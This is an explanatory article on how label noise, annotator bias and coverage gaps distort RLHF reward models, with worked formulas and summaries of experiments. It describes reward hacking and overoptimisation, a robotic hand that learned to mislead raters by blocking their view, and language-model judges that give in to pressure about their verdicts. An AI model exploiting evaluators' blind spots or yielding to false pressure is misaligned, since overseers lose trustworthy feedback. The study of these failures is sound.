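# Label noise, annotator bias and coverage gaps as separate failures of reward models

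## What are the three failures, and what does each do to the learned reward?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, representing how much a person would approve of the answer. Developers of language models fit it to the judgements of people or other AI systems, then train the language model to give answers that score well. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised its present form in 2017, and by 2023 systems including GPT-4, Claude, Bard and Llama 2-Chat depended on it (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

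The reward model's score is a proxy, and it can go wrong for at least three reasons. Random label noise comes from annotators' slips, which fall in no consistent direction. Systematic annotator bias arises when annotators share a taste, such as a preference for long answers, so their errors all lean in the same direction. A coverage gap occurs when the training data contains nothing relevant to some new kind of answer, so the model has no basis for scoring it even if every label is correct. All three produce the same symptom, a high score for a poor answer. Whether they need different treatment depends first on what each does to the fitted reward.

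### From a preference pair to a trained policy

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two answers, and a label for the better one. Developers collect comparisons mainly because people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write a good one. Annotators often mark their choice on a graded scale. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale without ties. Most developers then keep only which answer the annotator preferred. Both answers should come from the policy (the language model under training) or a closely related model, because models write differently and labels are most useful on the kind of text the policy will produce. Where an answer key or a program can check the answers, as in mathematics, developers can build pairs without annotators.

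A preference label does not record why the annotator chose one answer over another. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) uses a pair from PRISM, a public dataset, as its running example. The prompt asked who the president of South Africa was. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised the user to check a recent source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer, which was more accurate but also longer and more cautious. Determining which of these properties led to the choice requires many pairs in which they vary separately.

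To turn such labels into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and first served to rank items from paired comparisons. Each answer has a hidden reward r, and the chance that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Solving the equation for the difference in reward gives the log-odds of the preference, the logarithm of P / (1 − P). Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 2 gives 0.88.

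The fit is by maximum likelihood. The reward model scores both answers, and σ turns the difference between the scores, called the margin, into a predicted probability for the label that the annotator actually gave. Training adjusts the network to make those probabilities as high as possible across the dataset. Taking the logarithm and changing the sign gives the loss for a single pair, which Lambert derives line by line:

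loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The network is normally a pretrained language model whose next-word prediction layer is replaced by a small linear layer with one output.

Each pair affects the scores in proportion to 1 − σ(margin), so a pair that the model orders wrongly changes it much more than one it already orders correctly by a wide margin. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score leaves it unchanged. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, training reduces to logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. The data can then determine only those weights that change some reward difference, as Liu and colleagues point out, which is why coverage gaps arise.

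The Bradley–Terry model already allows for disagreement between annotators. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions about annotators that leads to this model. Every answer has a fixed true value. Each annotator adds a personal error to the value of each answer and picks the larger total. The difference between the two errors follows a standard logistic distribution, which is centred on zero. Under these assumptions, when the true values of two answers differ by two units, 12% of labels favour the worse answer even if no annotator is careless. The flipped labels discussed below are in addition to that 12%.

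With a reward model in hand, the developer can start optimising. The simplest method is best-of-N: sample N answers, score them all, keep the top one. Developers also train the policy on the winners, a technique called rejection sampling, which according to Manning's *Rejection Sampling* is among the most widely used and least documented in the field. The main alternative is reinforcement learning, which shifts the policy step by step toward high-scoring answers, normally under a KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from that of a reference model, usually the policy as it stood before this stage. The training objective is then the average reward minus β times the divergence, and the policy that maximises it has a simple form, given by Lambert:

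new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

Best-of-N also shifts the distribution, by a KL divergence of log N − (N − 1)/N. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses this formula to put the two methods on one axis. Even N = 1,000 gives a divergence of only about 6 nats (natural-logarithm units).

Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, so any change to the scores that preserves their order leaves the selected response the same. Under a KL penalty, the size of the gaps between scores also matters, because β sets how much extra reward is needed to offset each unit of divergence.

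### Older names for the same errors

Scientists distinguished random from systematic error long before machine learning. When a measurement is repeated, random error varies unpredictably between readings, while systematic error stays constant or changes predictably. Averaging reduces only the random error, so if a balance reads two grams too high, the average of a thousand weighings will still be about two grams too high.

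Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply the distinction between noise and bias to preference labels. They suppose that a judgement depends partly on the rater's current state, such as distress after hours of unpleasant material. If the effects of state are independent across raters and centred on a stable preference, they act as extra label noise and fade as labels accumulate. If one state is persistently common and pushes judgements one way, its effect survives averaging, even when raters are independent. Correlation between raters is a further problem because it lowers the effective number of observations. The paper presents a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, with no measurements of real raters yet. Its statistical point doesn't depend on the psychology, because what matters for any cause of error is whether the errors share a direction.

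Survey researchers draw a different distinction, between measurement error and coverage error. A measurement error is a wrong answer from someone in the sample. A coverage error arises when the sampling frame leaves people out, such as households without a telephone in a telephone poll, and better-worded questions can't fix it. A reward model's training set is also a sample, made up of prompts and answers instead of households. But because a reward model learns from differences between answers, a coverage gap can be either a region of prompts and answers missing from the training set or a difference between answers that never appeared within a pair.

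Research on learning from noisy labels sorts errors by what their probability depends on. Symmetric noise flips every label at the same rate. The rate of class-dependent noise varies with the true label, and the rate of instance-dependent noise varies with the example itself. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) credits the detailed analysis to Frénay and Verleysen, and *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) still uses the same classes. Other writers call the three classes noise completely at random, at random and not at random. In the crowd-labelling example of *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025), simple human slips are completely random and probably easy to fix, whereas errors on examples that people find hard are not at random and look harder to fix.

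The division of label noise into symmetric, class-dependent and instance-dependent types fits preference pairs awkwardly. The "class" of a pair is whether the left or the right answer is better, so class-dependent noise describes annotators who favour one side of the screen, and shuffling the order of the answers turns it into symmetric noise. Instance-dependent noise covers two different kinds of error. One comes from difficulty, since close pairs attract more errors than lopsided ones. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) simulates this by raising a temperature in the Bradley–Terry model, so that near-ties flip often and clear cases rarely, without favouring any particular property of the answers. The other comes from bias. If annotators share a preference for length, the probability of an error also depends on the pair, but all the resulting errors favour the longer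 answer. A method advertised for instance-dependent noise may therefore have been built for difficulty, bias or both, and a developer can't tell which from the term alone.

Casper and colleagues include all three failures in their catalogue of problems with human feedback, but they sort problems by pipeline stage and by whether better practice within RLHF could solve them. They class three problems as tractable: simple mistakes from limited time, attention or care; annotators with harmful biases; and annotator pools that do not represent the public. They class humans' vulnerability to being misled as fundamental, because a confident tone can win approval for a wrong answer and better staffing does not remove the incentive to mislead. In one robotics case, human raters judged a robotic hand from flat images, and the hand learned to move into their line of sight to the object instead of grasping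 it. The raters all made the same error because they saw the same misleading images.

Casper and colleagues discuss the coverage problem in their section on the reward model. They write that reward models can generalise badly from correctly labelled data because many different reward functions fit the same feedback, even with infinite data. They also note that mistakes can be correlated across annotators. For example, people whose job is to pick harmless text may come to prefer evasive answers, and what began as carelessness then behaves like bias. Annotators who disagree may also want different things. Agreement rates in three well-known RLHF projects ranged from 63% to 77%, and the usual methods treat all of the remaining disagreement as noise, which in effect favours the majority's preferences.

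### Flipped labels

A small example makes the effects exact. Suppose that the true reward of an answer is

2 × accuracy − 3 × fabricated sources

and that length counts for nothing. The reward model is a weighted sum of accuracy, fabricated sources and length, and it has as many training pairs as anyone could want. With clean labels, and pairs that vary in all three features, it recovers the weights 2, −3 and 0.

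Now let each label flip with probability e, whatever the pair. An answer that should win with probability p can collect the label in two ways: it wins and the label survives, or it loses and the label flips. Its new probability is

(1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

The distance from an even split is multiplied by 1 − 2e. As long as e is below one half, the better answer in each pair still gets most of the labels.

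Take two answers one unit apart in accuracy. The true log-odds are 2 and the better answer wins with probability 0.88. If 20% of labels flip, the probability falls to 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.88 = 0.73, which corresponds to log-odds of about 0.99. Half of the margin has gone. The loss is proportionally larger for wider margins:

| True log-odds | Clean probability | Probability with 20% flips | Log-odds with 20% flips | Share of margin left |
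|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 59% |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 57% |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 49% |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 1.22 | 41% |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 1.32 | 33% |

However lopsided the pair, its log-odds cannot exceed log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, because a fifth of the labels always go to the wrong side.

If the fitted scores keep their order, best-of-N picks the same answers as before. Under a KL penalty, however, the shrinkage makes the policy favour better answers less strongly. With β = 1 and two answers that the reference model gives equally often, the policy trained on clean labels gives the more accurate answer 7.4 times as often as the other, while the policy trained on flipped labels gives it 2.7 times as often. The noise acts like a heavier penalty, so the developer can offset much of it by lowering β.

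More labels reduce only the random part of this error. When 20% of labels are flipped, a hundred labels on pairs one unit apart in accuracy give an estimate of 0.99 with a standard error of 0.22. Ten thousand labels reduce the standard error to 0.02, but the gap between 0.99 and the true value of 2 remains because the flips themselves cause it. With a flip rate of e, it also takes about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels to find the better answer in a close pair equally reliably, or 2.8 times as many at a 20% rate.

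Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a related result for the whole pipeline. In their model, a policy with M comparisons and a KL budget of K chooses among answers with independent, normally distributed rewards. The largest possible gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of whichever is smaller, log M or K. Bradley–Terry noise in the labels changes only the constant factor. This noise flips labels more often on close pairs, unlike noise that flips them at a fixed rate. When log M is the smaller, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises its square root by only about a tenth.

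Trained networks show the shrinkage too. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), randomly swapping 16% of the labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference dataset, halved the mean margin of an 86-million-parameter model. Halving the margin of Gemma-2-2B, which has two billion parameters, took 33%. Pairwise accuracy did not fall in proportion to the margin, much as the formula predicts. Gemma kept more of its margin than the formula allows, since with a third of labels flipped no pair should keep more than about 35% of its log-odds. The formula assumes a perfect fit to unlimited data, which a real training run may not reach.

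Flipped labels still favour the better answer on average, but a reward model with few weights may lose that order when it has to extrapolate from them. This can happen because flipped labels no longer follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Under that model log-odds add up, so if A leads B by 2 and B leads C by 2, then A leads C by 4. After 20% of labels are flipped, the three leads become 0.99, 0.99 and 1.32, and no set of scores can reproduce them all. Fitting a model with few weights can then change the ratio between the weights as well as shrink them. Suppose half of the training pairs differ only by one unit of accuracy, and the other half only by one unit of fabricated sources. The fitted weights are 0.99 and −1.22, so a unit of fabrication offsets 1.23 units of accuracy when it should offset 1.5. An answer with 1.4 more units of accuracy and one more unit of fabricated sources than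 its rival should lose by 0.2, but in the fitted model it wins by nearly as much. Direct labels on that pair would still favour the right answer, 53 to 47.

### A shared taste for length

Next, suppose that no label flips but that annotators like length, and without noticing it add 0.8 to an answer's value for every unit. Their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model perfectly well. They just follow it for another reward:

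2 × accuracy − 3 × fabricated sources + 0.8 × length

With unlimited data, the fit returns exactly these weights. More generally, if annotators judge by r + b, where b is any function of the prompt and the answer, a sufficiently flexible reward model converges to r + b (up to a constant for each prompt), because no term in the loss separates r from b. *ABC-Align* (2026) builds its synthetic tests this way. The true reward is linear in 20 features, and the biased teacher's weights are the true weights plus a fixed random direction multiplied by a chosen intensity. Raising the intensity makes more of the teacher's labels disagree with the true reward.

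An answer that is one unit longer than its rival and 0.25 units less accurate is worse by 0.5, so it should win with probability 0.38. The annotators instead judge it better by 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, so it wins with probability 0.57. A majority vote over more annotators with the same bias would only make the worse answer win more reliably.

The number of bad labels is no larger than before. Changing about 20 labels in every hundred raises the probability from 0.38 to 0.57 if every change favours the longer answer. Random flips at a 20% rate would have left that answer with 43% of the labels, and it would still have lost. Both kinds of error can satisfy a standard condition from the theory of noisy labels. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) requires that, for every input, the two error rates (mistaking the first class for the second, and the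 reverse) sum to less than one, so that the noisy label remains informative about the true one. Here annotators reject the shorter answer in about 32% of the cases where it should win and need never make the opposite error. The two rates then sum to 0.32, yet 57% of the labels favour the worse answer.

More labels reduce the scatter here too, but the estimated length weight approaches 0.8 when the true weight is 0. Held-out labels from the same annotators share the bias, so a low test loss is no evidence against it. Optimisation makes the problem worse because longer answers are easier to write than more accurate ones, and in this reward model one unit of length adds as much reward as 0.4 units of accuracy. Lambert lists verbosity among the known biases of preference data, along with formatting habits, agreement with the user's stated beliefs, and a disproportionate weight on how an answer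 begins.

### A difference that never came up

Finally, let every label be as good as the Bradley–Terry model allows, with no flips and no taste for length, but let no training pair differ in fabricated sources. Perhaps none of the answers has any. Perhaps both answers in a pair always have the same number, which comes to the same thing. For one pair, the gradient of the loss with respect to a feature's weight is

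−(1 − σ(margin)) × (chosen answer's feature − rejected answer's feature)

and for fabricated sources the last factor is always zero. The weight never moves. A million more pairs of this kind add a million more zeros, so this error, unlike the scatter from flipped labels, does not respond to the size of the dataset at all. The weight ends up wherever initialisation left it, or at zero if the developer adds a regularisation term that pulls idle weights toward zero. Most reward models, Lambert notes, have no regularisation beyond the loss itself.

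Suppose the learned weight on fabricated sources ends at zero. An answer with one unit of accuracy and one unit of fabricated sources then scores 2, although its true reward is 2 − 3 = −1. An honest answer with half a unit of accuracy scores 1, which is also its true reward. Best-of-N would choose the answer with fabricated sources, and someone auditing the training labels would find no mistakes.

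A real network has no separate parameter for fabricated sources. The reward model inherits its internal features from pretraining, and training on accuracy or tone also changes the scores of other properties that share parameters with them. The score for an unseen property therefore depends on which trained properties it shares parameters with. That score could be roughly right, but there is some evidence that the default is not neutral. *Aligning to Illusions* swapped half of the labels, which left them with no information. The scores' correlation with answer length still rose from 0.16 with clean labels to a moderate 0.39, even though the swapped labels did not favor longer answers.

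Gao and colleagues trained reward models on labels that were correct by construction. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward and labelled each comparison in favour of the answer it scored higher, so the labels had no flips or bias relative to that standard. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and then optimised policies against them. True reward rose at first and later fell while the learned score kept climbing, a pattern known as overoptimisation.

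Gao and colleagues also worked out the effect of independent random error in the score alone. If the learned score equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high score raises the true reward by less than it raises the score. On average, the fraction of an answer's above-average score that comes from true reward equals the variance of the true reward divided by the sum of both variances, and the rest is noise. True reward therefore keeps rising with the score, but more slowly. For true reward to fall as the score rises, the errors must take a different form, and bad labels could not have caused such errors in this experiment. Limited data and limited model size both contributed, since more comparisons and larger reward models each gave better results, but the design does not separate either of them from gaps in coverage.

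## How much random label noise can a reward model tolerate?

The best-known evidence that neural networks tolerate random label noise comes from image classification. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits in ten classes. They kept every correctly labelled image and added copies with random labels. With 100 random labels for each clean one, about 11 labels in 101 were correct, compared with 10 by chance. A convolutional network trained on this mixture still classified 91% of the test images correctly. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, a larger network reached 85% with ten random labels for each clean one.

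Most earlier studies replaced clean labels with wrong ones, so more noise also meant fewer clean labels. Rolnick and colleagues held the number of clean labels fixed. They attribute the result to gradients from random labels roughly cancelling within a training batch, while gradients from clean labels add up. The network still needed more clean labels as noise increased. To reach 90% accuracy, it needed about 2,000 when each came with 10 random labels, and 10,000 when each came with 50. Including random labels, the training set grew from 22,000 examples to 510,000.

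A random label on a preference pair is right half the time, so adding 100 random labels to each clean one is equivalent to flipping 49.5% of labels. In theory, even that much noise is tolerable. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that a two-class network can reach the lowest possible error rate as data grows without limit, provided that errors are equally likely in both directions and affect fewer than half of the labels. Such errors don't change which label is more likely. The proof also requires the network's estimates of the class probabilities to converge to the true ones.

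Developers train reward models on tens or hundreds of thousands of preference pairs, and many of the labels are wrong before any experimenter adds noise. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) cites figures showing that between 19% and 37% of crowd workers' preferences on one benchmark disagreed with expert judgement.

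### Early flipping experiments

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped labels in four public preference datasets, then used the datasets to train reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They concluded that performance barely changes until 30–40% of labels are flipped. With 30% flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. On UltraFeedback, a dataset in which a language model rated the answers, they kept 93–95%.

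Reporting a reward model's accuracy as a percentage of the best accuracy makes the loss from label noise look smaller than it is, because guessing already gets half of the pairs right. Suppose a model scores 70% with clean labels. If it keeps 95% of that accuracy, it scores 66.5% and has lost about a sixth of its advantage over guessing. If it keeps 79%, it scores about 55% and has lost nearly three quarters of that advantage.

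Shen and colleagues also found that as the noise increased, the predicted probability of the better answer moved towards 0.5 on RewardBench, a public benchmark of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. Calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, fell from 0.183 to 0.086 for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback with 30% of labels flipped. This drop isn't a useful improvement, because a model that gives every pair a probability of 0.5 has no calibration error, provided that the test includes each pair in both orders.

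*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reports a similar plateau followed by a clear drop. A 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on HH-RLHF ordered 63.3% of pairs correctly with no added label flips, 62.9% with 20% of labels flipped, and 57.0% with 40% flipped. At 40%, the model had lost about half of its advantage over guessing.

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) replaced a share of the grades in a seven-grade preference dataset with random ones. A random grade points the wrong way only three times in seven, so replacing a quarter of the grades reverses about 11% of the labels. The average RewardBench accuracy of their 8-billion-parameter model fell from 84% to 80% with a quarter of the grades replaced, to 76% with half, and to 53% with all of them. Accuracy fell sooner on harder comparisons. With half of the grades replaced, it was down 5 points on ordinary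 chat, 9 on difficult chat and 19 on reasoning. Reasoning accuracy then rose by 10 points with three quarters replaced, so the figure for any one category is rough.

### Swaps that people and language models miss

For *Aligning to Illusions*, whose margin measurements appeared above, Wenbin Wu recruited 50 people online and asked each to choose the better answer in 20 pairs from HH-RLHF. After some of the choices, Wu showed participants the chosen answer alone and asked for a reason. On four trials per person, Wu showed the rejected answer instead, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one". Participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. In 21% of cases, their reasons described the rejected answer, for instance by praising a list of steps that only it contained. In another 35%, their reasons matched their original choice, but they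 raised no objection.

The experiment measures whether annotators would catch a corrupted record, not how often they err, because their original clicks were genuine preferences. It suggests that asking annotators to explain their labels is a weak check. Professional annotation tools often keep both answers on the screen, which may make swaps easier to notice. Corrupted records do occur in practice. Wu cites a scoring bug in UltraFeedback that went unnoticed for months until someone inspected examples by hand. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

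Wu then tested fifteen language models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, that might replace human annotators. Each model chose an answer and explained why, and Wu replied as though it had chosen the other one. Nine models almost always corrected the mistake, while the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. Some of the successful models seem to have relied on their earlier explanation, since DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 52% when Wu asked for a choice without reasons. Open pressure was far more effective than a calm false statement. The median model gave in 91% of the time when Wu said that the other answer was much better and asked it to reconsider. These weaknesses matter for pipelines that ask a judge to confirm or revise its verdict, but not for those that record only the first verdict.

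### Halved margins and the flip formula

In the third experiment, Wu trained reward models on 160,800 HH-RLHF pairs with 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of labels swapped at random, and tested them on 8,552 unaltered pairs. The halving points given earlier come from this experiment. They were about 16% of labels swapped for DeBERTa, the 86-million-parameter model, and 33% for Gemma-2-2B.

The flip formula gives different halving points. If a fraction e of labels is flipped, 1 − 2e of a very small margin survives, so the margin halves when 25% of labels are flipped. Wider margins halve sooner, at about 20% for true log-odds of 2 and 15% for log-odds of 3. DeBERTa's halving point would fit pairs with log-odds near 2.7, which is a wide margin for a dataset on which the model got only about two thirds of pairs right. Gemma's halving point is at a higher flip rate than the formula allows for any pair.

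Part of the mismatch may come from the method. Wu estimated the halving points by fitting an S-shaped curve to five swap rates, none of them between 30% and 50%, where Gemma's halving point falls. Both models also trained on the data only once. If Gemma had not yet reached its full margins on clean labels, there was less margin for noise to reduce.

The dataset's original errors, which Wu puts at 10–15% of labels, add to the total. If 12.5% of labels are already wrong, randomly swapping 16% of all labels brings the total to about 25% rather than 28.5%, because some swaps correct wrong labels.

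### Why accuracy hides the damage

With 10% of labels swapped, DeBERTa's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, from about 67%. Yet the model ordered 11% of the test pairs differently from the model trained on unswapped labels. Each reordered pair either becomes wrong or becomes right, so the two figures together determine how many went each way:

| Labels swapped | Accuracy lost (points) | Pairs reordered | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
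|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 11% | 6% | 5% |
| 30% | 4.5 | 20% | 12% | 8% |
| 50% | 17.4 | 44% | 31% | 13% |

With 10% of labels swapped, nearly as many pairs moved from wrong to right as from right to wrong, and accuracy measures only the net change. Some of these moves probably reflect ordinary variation between training runs. "Right" means agreement with HH-RLHF's labels, which are unreliable, since Wu's participants agreed with them on only 56% of pairs. A statistical test that compares two models pair by pair is more sensitive and detected 20% swaps every time, but it requires a model known to be clean.

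Accuracy also ignores the size of the margin. A pair counts as correct whether the better answer leads by 2 or by 0.02. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that if a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the answers a policy is likely to produce, the policy improves very slowly during reinforcement learning, even when the reward model ranks every answer correctly.

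Developers commonly normalise rewards before training a policy, as Razin and colleagues did in their experiments. This undoes any uniform shrinkage, so halving the margin does not necessarily halve the reward model's quality. But flipped labels shrink wide margins proportionally more than narrow ones. Normalising can't restore the original ratios, and it amplifies any random error in the scores along with the signal. The damage is therefore greater than accuracy indicates, but it can be less than the drop in mean margin indicates.

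### From noisy scores to worse answers

A more direct measure is the quality of the answers that a reward model selects. Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, used each reward model to select answers by best-of-N, and scored the selections with the reward model trained on unswapped labels. Selection by a clean model raised that score by 0.335. The gain shrank as the share of swapped labels rose, and at 50% selection did no better than picking an answer at random. Each model's score for its own selections kept rising with N, because the highest of 64 scores is at least as high as the highest of 32.

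The judge was the clean reward model, which learned from the same dataset, so the experiment measures how far selection drifts from that model's preferences rather than people's. If the clean model overrates long answers, its scores won't reveal the same bias in a corrupted model. Wu also didn't train a policy with reinforcement learning.

Gao, Alon and Metzler trained policies using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the policy to preference pairs without a separate reward model. An 11-billion-parameter reward model supplied the true preferences. They measured the win rate, which is how often the trained policy's answer beat the starting model's. Each additional 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points when noise was below 30%, and by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. Training still helped at 45% noise. A stronger KL penalty generally failed to limit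 the damage and sometimes made it worse. This fits the flip formula, in which noise already acts like a heavier penalty.

### Training on noise alone

At 50% noise, where the labels carry no information, Gao, Alon and Metzler's policies lost to the starting model more often than they won.

Wu's finding about length offers one possible reason. When half of the labels are swapped, the best fit gives every pair a margin of zero. A real network only comes close to zero, and its scores still depend on features from pretraining. Even small remaining differences put the answers in order, and in Wu's models that order partly followed length. The correlation of 0.39 reported above is a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the scores, so it is not directly comparable to the clean model's linear correlation of 0.16. The linear correlation rose to 0.29 with 30% of labels swapped, then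 fell to 0.15 at 50%, where the scores were packed close to zero. The rise up to 30% is therefore better evidence that noise makes a reward model rely more on length. Wu did not isolate why longer answers scored higher than shorter ones.

Random errors in labels can produce consistent errors in scores. As the signal from the labels weakens, the network's existing tendencies account for more of each score. Best-of-N picks the highest-scoring response even when those tendencies create only a small difference in score, and normalisation before reinforcement learning enlarges such differences. It is reasonable to call random noise harmless only while the labels affect scores more than those tendencies do.

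### Data, model size and the pairs affected

The amount of data largely determines where the plateau ends. By the 1/(1 − 2e)² rule given earlier, finding the better answer in a close pair takes about 6 times as many labels at 30% noise as it would without noise, 25 times as many at 40% and 100 times as many at 45%. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) derives the same dependence on the noise rate for DPO and related methods.

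This rule also helps explain why accuracy stays high for so long. With 30% of labels flipped, the 160,800 pairs of HH-RLHF carry roughly as much information as 26,000 pairs without the added flips, or 16% of the dataset. Shen and colleagues found that 10–25% of HH-RLHF is enough to reach 95% of the full dataset's accuracy, so a model should lose only about 5% of its accuracy. Their models lost between 7% and 21% on that dataset, so flipping labels reduced accuracy somewhat more than discarding the equivalent number of pairs would have.

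Aouad and colleagues tested noise at a larger scale. They drew 300,000 labels from the Bradley–Terry model, and 33.6% of them disagreed with the true reward. As the number of comparisons increased, the best gain from best-of-N still followed the square-root law described earlier, as it did with noiseless labels. For their smallest reward model, the law explained 95% of the variation instead of 99%. They suspect that averaging out the noise takes more comparisons.

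Larger models usually tolerate more noise, but not always. When Rolnick and colleagues trained networks on MNIST with 100 random labels for each clean one, the simplest network reached 40% accuracy and the convolutional network reached 91%. Im and Li found a Llama model with 3 billion parameters less robust than one with 8 billion. They attribute this to the greater distance between the larger model's average internal representations of the two classes of example. Wu's comparison of DeBERTa and Gemma also suggests that larger models are more robust, although the two differ in architecture as well as size. In Shen and colleagues' experiments on HH-RLHF, however, the 7-billion-parameter base model kept only 79% of its best accuracy with 30% of labels flipped, while the 350-million-parameter model kept 89%.

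The effect of label noise also depends on which pairs are mislabeled, and real errors are not spread evenly. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that complex or ambiguous prompts attract more disagreement. Wu compared swapping the 30% of pairs with the lowest margins and the 30% with the highest. Swapping low-margin pairs nearly destroyed the signal in both models, and DeBERTa ordered 40% of test pairs differently from the clean model. Swapping high-margin pairs changed the order of only 23%, close to the 20% for random swaps at the same rate.

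Wu attributes the result to the reward model learning mostly from close pairs. This is true when the labels are correct, but a reversed label on a clear pair should have a large effect, because a model changes most in response to the pairs it gets badly wrong. The result is therefore surprising, and it is hard to interpret because Wu does not state how the pairs' margins were measured.

Gao, Alon and Metzler, by contrast, found that uniform flips and two kinds of noise that fall mostly on close pairs did similar harm at the same overall rate. In their experiment, even the closest pairs were mislabeled at most about half the time, whereas Wu reversed every label in the targeted group. More data can recover the right order for close pairs when most of their labels are correct. When most of the labels in a group are wrong, more data only reinforces the reward model's wrong ordering, even if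 the error rate across the whole dataset is well below one half.

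## Are systematic errors worse than random errors at the same rate?

The formulas given earlier imply that systematic errors are worse than random ones when data is unlimited. Random flips shrink a reward model's margins, whereas a taste shared by annotators adds a term to the reward, and training on more labels only makes the model estimate that term more precisely. Researchers have argued over whether the difference matters in practice, and several have tested it by holding the error rate fixed and changing only which labels are wrong.

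### The dispute over predictable errors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects advanced AI to cause human extinction, gives rater error as one of his reasons. He argues that people who rate answers make systematic mistakes that an observer could describe briefly and predict. A learner that predicts the ratings as well as possible must therefore predict the mistakes too. If developers then optimise a powerful system for predicted ratings, it will produce answers that exploit those mistakes, and he expects the result to be fatal.

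In an online forum debate in 2024, one participant asked how this fits with the robustness of neural networks to label noise. Rolnick and colleagues had trained accurate digit classifiers on data in which wrong labels far outnumbered right ones. Some of their experiments used biased noise, concentrating the wrong labels on easily confused classes, and accuracy stayed high there too. By analogy, biased ratings should reduce performance only slightly.

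Another participant replied that the right label remained the most common one in almost all of these tests. At the most extreme setting, one wrong label became as common as the right one, and accuracy fell from nearly 90% to about 50%. Yudkowsky's argument is about cases where raters pick the wrong answer more often than the right one, and the experiments included none.

The first side was not persuaded, because a bias that affects a minority of labels is still a predictable error, so test error should have risen steadily as the bias grew, but it barely rose. The other side attributed this to the test. If annotators label 20% of ones as sevens, a network that fits those labels well will give "seven" a probability of about 20% when shown a one. Accuracy counts only the network's top guess, so it doesn't reflect the learned error until that probability reaches half. This explanation is incomplete,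 since the published curves fall somewhat earlier than it predicts, perhaps because the networks had limited data.

For reward models, the second side has the better argument, because a reward model's scores depend on label frequencies, not only on which label is most common. Take the annotators from the earlier example, who value a unit of accuracy at 2 and a unit of length at 0.8. In half of the training pairs, one answer is a unit more accurate and the lengths are equal. In the other half, the accuracy gap is the same, but the less accurate answer is one unit longer. The more accurate answer gets 88% of the labels in the first half and 77% in the second, so the majority is right on every pair. A reward model fitted to these labels still gives length a weight of 0.8. It therefore scores an answer that is one unit less accurate and three units longer than its rival 0.4 higher. So a bias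 can change how the model ranks new answers even if it never changes the majority label in the training data.

### What students copy from weaker supervisors

Both sides also cited 2023 experiments in which OpenAI researchers trained larger models from the GPT-4 family on labels produced by smaller ones. The setup stands in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. The larger models usually became more accurate than the smaller models that supervised them. On standard language tasks, they recovered more than 20% of the gap between the smaller model's accuracy and the accuracy the larger model reached when trained on correct labels. The largest models often recovered more than half.

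Results were much worse for reward modelling, where students recovered only about 10% of the gap on the preference data that OpenAI used for ChatGPT's reward models. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data, which suggests that it had begun to learn the supervisor's errors.

One participant in the forum debate used the published curves for language tasks to estimate how much error such copying causes. The supervisor was right about 60% of the time. A typical student disagreed with the supervisor on about 10% of the items the supervisor got right, and repeated about 70% of the supervisor's errors. The student was therefore wrong on about 6% + 28% = 34% of all items, and the participant attributed the 28 points to errors learned from the supervisor.

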